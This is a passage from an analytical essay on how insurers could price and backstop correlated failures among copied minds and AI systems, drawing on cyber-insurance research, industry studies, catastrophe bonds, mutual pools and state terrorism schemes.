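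Correlation within a firm affects whether it wants insurance, since it makes a ruinous year more likely, while correlation between firms raises the premium because the insurer needs more capital. In *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Böhme and Kataria use both correlations to work out when a market can exist. Insurance should work best against risks like a dishonest employee, who may ruin one firm without affecting others.

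Failures among copied minds could be too correlated to insure cheaply. A hospital whose doctors all come from one clan has a strong reason to buy insurance, but if every other hospital employs the same clan, the insurer can't offer it cheaply because they could all claim at once. The insurer's risk would be lower if each hospital used a different clan. A single breakdown could still leave a hospital without doctors, though, and a payout wouldn't fully make up for their loss.

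Even a weak correlation between policies can greatly increase the claims an insurer must be able to pay. Böhme and Kataria estimated such correlation from the records of decoy computers that attract attacks. One of the models they fitted, the beta-binomial, lets the chance of failure vary from one period to the next. In the invented example, if the average chance stays at 1% and the failure correlation, ρ, is only 0.01, then under this model the insurer must be able to pay claims on about 7% of its policies, compared with 1.3% if they were independent. The premium rises to about 0.015.

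If losses were independent, an insurer that grew from 10,000 policies to a million would need a tenth as much capital per policy. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between losses, the capital needed per policy would hardly change, because a bad year would raise losses across all the policies. Researchers have measured far higher values of ρ for AI models, though from test questions and not from yearly losses.

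Contagion is even harder to price. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) treats it separately from shared exposure, using models of how the insured parties are connected. An insurer of copies would have to know which copies communicate with each other as well as which share a template.

### How insurers treat AI

Insurers have not yet had to pay for a large shared failure of AI models. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes claims followed by Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, including accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could cost the industry around $100 million, but AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. It says the confirmed claims understate the problem, partly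 because insurers record some AI losses under older headings such as crime or cyber insurance. One would expect a modest total before a rare shared failure, so it isn't reassuring about that risk.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases in which reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year. He warns that this growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, so insurers shouldn't treat it as an estimate of losses. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Eling thinks insurers can cover operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost. He considers failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure, and recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

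The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint study with Zurich Insurance Group, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which reaches a similar conclusion. It separates concentration, where many organisations rely on one provider, from correlation, where separately supplied systems fail alike because they share data, design or ways of reaching decisions. In *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, Cueto (2026) describes the study's four zones of risk:

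| Zone | Example for copied minds |
|---|---|
| Limited losses that insurers understand and can in principle cover | One copy misreads an invoice |
| Identifiable causes that can affect many organisations at once | A date bug in the emulator |
| Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | A copy makes a strange decision after an update |
| Systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance | A clan breaks down for an unknown reason |

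The examples are invented, but they suggest that an operator could make copies easier to insure by finding and documenting a clan's weaknesses. This might move a risk from the last zone to the second, where an insurer can at least estimate it. The study predicts that risks will move between zones as controls and the ability to recover improve.

The study is better evidence of what insurers fear than of how likely those fears are to come true. It rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* says Zurich commissioned it. As Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes, the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

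Some insurers have begun excluding AI risks without waiting for better figures. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, a firm that drafts policy wording, to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several other types of liability policy, which would apply to almost any use of AI. But Cueto relays a Reuters report from August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions.

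An exclusion protects the insurer from a correlation it can't estimate. The customer keeps the risk, and may not know it if the exclusion is easy to miss in a policy bought for another purpose. The Zurich study lists more exclusions among the early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable, along with rising premiums, lower limits and stricter documentation requirements.

Insurers also depend on AI. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that an outage at one large AI or cloud provider could spread quickly to its customers, including banks and insurers, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. More than 75% of firms in the City of London already use AI, with insurers among the biggest users, and some AI systems process insurance claims. One outage could therefore cause many claims at once and stop insurers from handling them.

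### A clan that insures its own members

Hanson expects clans to become units of finance and liability, partly because ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. That trust would make a clan quite a good insurer against independent losses. Suppose a clan has a million members, and each has a 1% chance per year of a hardware fault that costs 1 unit. If each member pays about 0.01 units a year, the fund collects about 10,000 units, and the claims come to roughly the same amount.

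If the 1% is instead the chance that the whole clan breaks down, the fund will owe a million units when that happens and have only 10,000. The members have been paying themselves, without transferring the risk to anyone who could bear it. Filling the fund would take a century, and there is a 63% chance that the breakdown would come first. They would also have to keep the savings outside the clan, for example in computers that other clans rent, because loans to the clan's own members would lose their value just when the fund needed the money.

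Clan liability also fails when too many copies fail at once. If a swindler tricks one copy into handing over a client's money, her clan can repay the client, and it then has a good reason to look for the same weakness in its other members. If the trick works on a million copies, the clan's debts exceed its assets and the clients recover very little. A clan can't lose more than it owns, so beyond that point it has no financial reason to care how much larger the losses get. Lawmakers could address this by requiring every clan to buy liability cover from an insurer that doesn't share its template.

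An operator that employs the copies has a similar incentive to go uninsured. A total failure would bankrupt it with or without a policy, and until then it saves the premium.

### Premiums that depend on a template's share

An outside insurer could give employers a reason to use smaller clans. Suppose its 10,000 policies cover 4,000 copies from one large clan and 1,000 from each of six small ones. Each clan has a 1% chance per year of failing as a whole, independently of the others. Under the 99.9% standard, the insurer must be able to pay 4,000 units, enough to cover the large clan's failure. It doesn't have to cover the large clan and at least one other failing in the same year, because the chance of that is about one in 1,700, below the standard's cutoff of one in 1,000.

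One more policy on the large clan raises that requirement by a full unit, so it costs the insurer 0.01 in expected claims and about 0.079 for capital. One more policy on a small clan doesn't raise it. The insurer could charge 0.089 per policy for the large clan and 0.009 for the small ones, and the premiums would exactly cover its costs. The small clans pay slightly less than their expected losses because their premiums help build the fund that would pay the large clan's claims.

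If a unit is one copy's yearly output, an employer who switches to a small clan saves 8% of that output. This equals the gap in output between the best and worst of the five templates in the earlier example, so many employers would probably switch.

Insurance has an advantage over a government levy on large clans because an insurer, unlike an official, stands to lose its own money if it sets the price too low. But shareholders can lose no more than the insurer's capital, so they may prefer a cheap policy that brings in customers for decades and then bankrupts the company. A regulator would still have to set the insurer's minimum capital, which requires an estimate of the chance of total failure, just as setting the levy would.

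The premium also reflects only insured losses. If the large clan's failure would leave a city without electricity, and nobody has to compensate the residents, the premium will not include their losses.

Besides charging premiums, insurers might refuse to cover an operator who doesn't release changes in stages or keep a tested reserve, much as fire insurers ask about sprinklers. This would affect even operators who ignore advice, provided the law or their customers required them to be insured.

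### What an insurer would have to see

To set such a price, the insurer would need to know at least these things:

- which template each copy came from, and when it separated
- which emulator, instructions and sources of information the copies share
- how often different templates fail on the same tests
- who holds snapshots of each template, and how well they guard them
- what caused each earlier claim

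The last item is easy to neglect. An insurer that doesn't record which template was involved may estimate the average loss correctly and price each policy reasonably, yet badly underestimate how many claims could come at once. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) makes the related point that a link between two AI models may show up only as a pattern of complaints and lawsuits against seemingly unrelated firms, without any single dramatic failure to reveal it.

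An owner could disguise a popular template to make it cheaper to insure, as well as to evade a cap or a levy. The owner could sell copies through ten firms under ten names, give each version a different manner of speaking, and store its neurons in a different order so that the files don't match. In the invented example, an insurer that believed it was covering ten independent templates would charge 0.025 instead of 0.089 and hold only enough to pay 2,000 units. When the template failed, the insurer would owe 10,000, and each customer would get a fifth of their claim.

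Copies might help to expose a shared origin. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, and to be able to verify the identity of those they deal with. He also expects short-lived copies to do audits without revealing their clients' secrets. Such a copy could examine two templates in a sealed computer, report only whether they had a common origin, and then end.

Unrelated templates can share a weakness too, so the insurer should also test how often they fail together. A seller who knew the test questions could train each version to answer them differently without changing anything else about it, so the insurer would have to keep the questions secret and change them often.

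An insurer that refused to pay because a seller had disguised copies of one mind as different versions would punish an employer who may not have known. A better contract would hold the seller liable, but a seller whose only product has just failed probably won't have the money to pay. The insurer could ask the seller for a deposit in advance and return it after several years in which the versions have failed separately.

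Even an honest seller may disagree with the insurer about the cause of a failure. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* states the general principle that insurers must be able to understand a risk and attribute it to someone. If a clan breaks down after an update, the emulator's maker may blame the template, and the template's owner may blame the employer's long hours. All three may have different insurers. A court could take years to decide, during which copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through several thousand years. It would be better for one insurer to pay at once and argue with the others afterwards.

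### Catastrophe bonds, mutual pools and the state

When a loss is too large for one insurer, somebody else has to stand behind it. The Zurich study suggests that especially large AI losses may need joint public and private schemes, and gives those for natural disasters and terrorism as examples. The main options differ in who puts up the money and when:

| Backstop | Source of the money | When it runs out |
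|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who deposit it in advance | When the loss exceeds the deposit, or the event doesn't match the contract |
| Mutual pool | Other members of the pool | When the members fail together |
| State reinsurance | Taxes and government borrowing | At a legal cap, or when taxpayers have failed too |

Investors in a catastrophe bond deposit money in a trust and receive interest well above the usual rate. If a defined disaster happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, the insurer keeps the deposit. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Beazley arranged the first such bond for cyber risk in 2023, for $45 million, far less than a major outage could cost.

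For copied minds, the contract could require the trust to pay if more than 10% of a clan stops working within an hour. Nobody would have to examine a million separate claims, and the trust would already hold the money. But a clan with corrupted judgement might keep working, in which case the trust would pay nothing.

Investors charge fairly little to take on hurricane risk because a storm in Florida hardly affects their other investments. If they wanted 4% a year on top of the expected loss, the premium in the single-template example would fall from 0.089 to about 0.05. But they might want far more than 4%, because the collapse of a clan that did much of the world's work would also wreck most of their other investments. If anyone could buy this protection, a thief with a universal exploit could buy some and then use the exploit, so the law would have to limit it to people who would suffer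 the loss.

Mutual pools suit clans better, as long as each member is a different clan. Suppose 1,000 equal-sized clans form a pool, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. In 99.9% of years, at most 21 will fail. The premium is about 0.011, compared with 0.089 for a clan that held all the capital itself.

The American nuclear industry has an insurance pool that collects most of its money after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The operators therefore have a reason to monitor one another's safety, and clans in a similar pool would have a reason to look for flaws in one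 another's templates. The scheme relies on the other reactors still earning money. If all 1,000 clans ran on one emulator and it failed, or if they had all adopted the same harmful tweak, none of them would be able to contribute.

A state can cover larger losses because it can borrow after the disaster and repay the debt over decades. Britain's Pool Re, which insurers set up with the government in 1993 after a series of IRA bombings, collects premiums for terrorism cover and can borrow from the Treasury without a fixed limit if its fund runs out. The United States created its scheme after the attacks of September 2001. Under its 2019 renewal, the government pays 80% of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, and the total is capped at $100 billion a year.

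Cheap state insurance could make a monoculture worse. If the government charged only the expected loss of 0.01 for copies of a single template, it would subsidize their employers by nearly 0.08 per copy each year, and employers would no longer pay more for relying on one clan. To prevent this, the government would have to charge more for large clans, as a private insurer would.

Terrorism schemes also assume that an attack destroys a small part of the economy and that the rest can pay for the damage. A government that gets 40% of its taxes from the work of one clan would lose that revenue just when it had to pay for the clan's collapse. Other countries could lend to it if they employed different clans, but if they all employed the same one, they would all need to borrow at once.

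### When the insurers are copies too

Insurers in an economy of copied minds would want to employ copies of the best claims handler. A breakdown among those copies could then disable the claims office on the same day as the policyholders. If the copies were all vulnerable to the same manipulation, a thief who had rehearsed on a stolen snapshot of the claims handler could persuade every insurer to pay false claims, exhausting their money before any real disaster.

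Bias is a danger even without an attacker. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem for ems than family nepotism is for people, and thinks it could make professional experts less reliable. An assessor deciding whether her own clan had hidden a weakness would be judging people who share her memories, habits and reputation.

An insurer should therefore staff its claims office from clans it covers lightly or not at all, and hold its money in assets that don't depend on the clans it covers heavily. Its reinsurer, its auditors and the courts that settle disputes need the same separation. This seems possible with 1,000 clans, but somebody would have to check that the last healthy office in the chain was independent. A simple program could instead make a fixed payment when a clan stops working. That would avoid the need for judgement, but it would bring back the risk of a software fault.

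Solvency also has to include the ability to supply replacement workers, because cash may not buy enough of them after a clan fails. Suppose a hospital has insured a year of its doctors' wages, and the clan that supplies them breaks down everywhere. Hospitals worldwide will try to hire the remaining doctors. If wages double, the payment buys six months of work, and if no other clan has trained as doctors, it buys none at first. A contract for healthy copies and computers to run them on would be more useful than cash. To honor it, the insurer would have to keep trained templates from other clans and periodically prove that it could start them, in effect running one of the reserves described earlier.

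Both the copies and their employers should be able to claim. If only the employer receives the money, it may make more by letting a clan break down than by giving it lighter work. Insurers normally guard against this by making the customer bear part of each loss. Setting aside a share of the payment for the damaged copies' care would also help. A trustee from another clan would spend it, because copies who have all broken down together can't file a claim.
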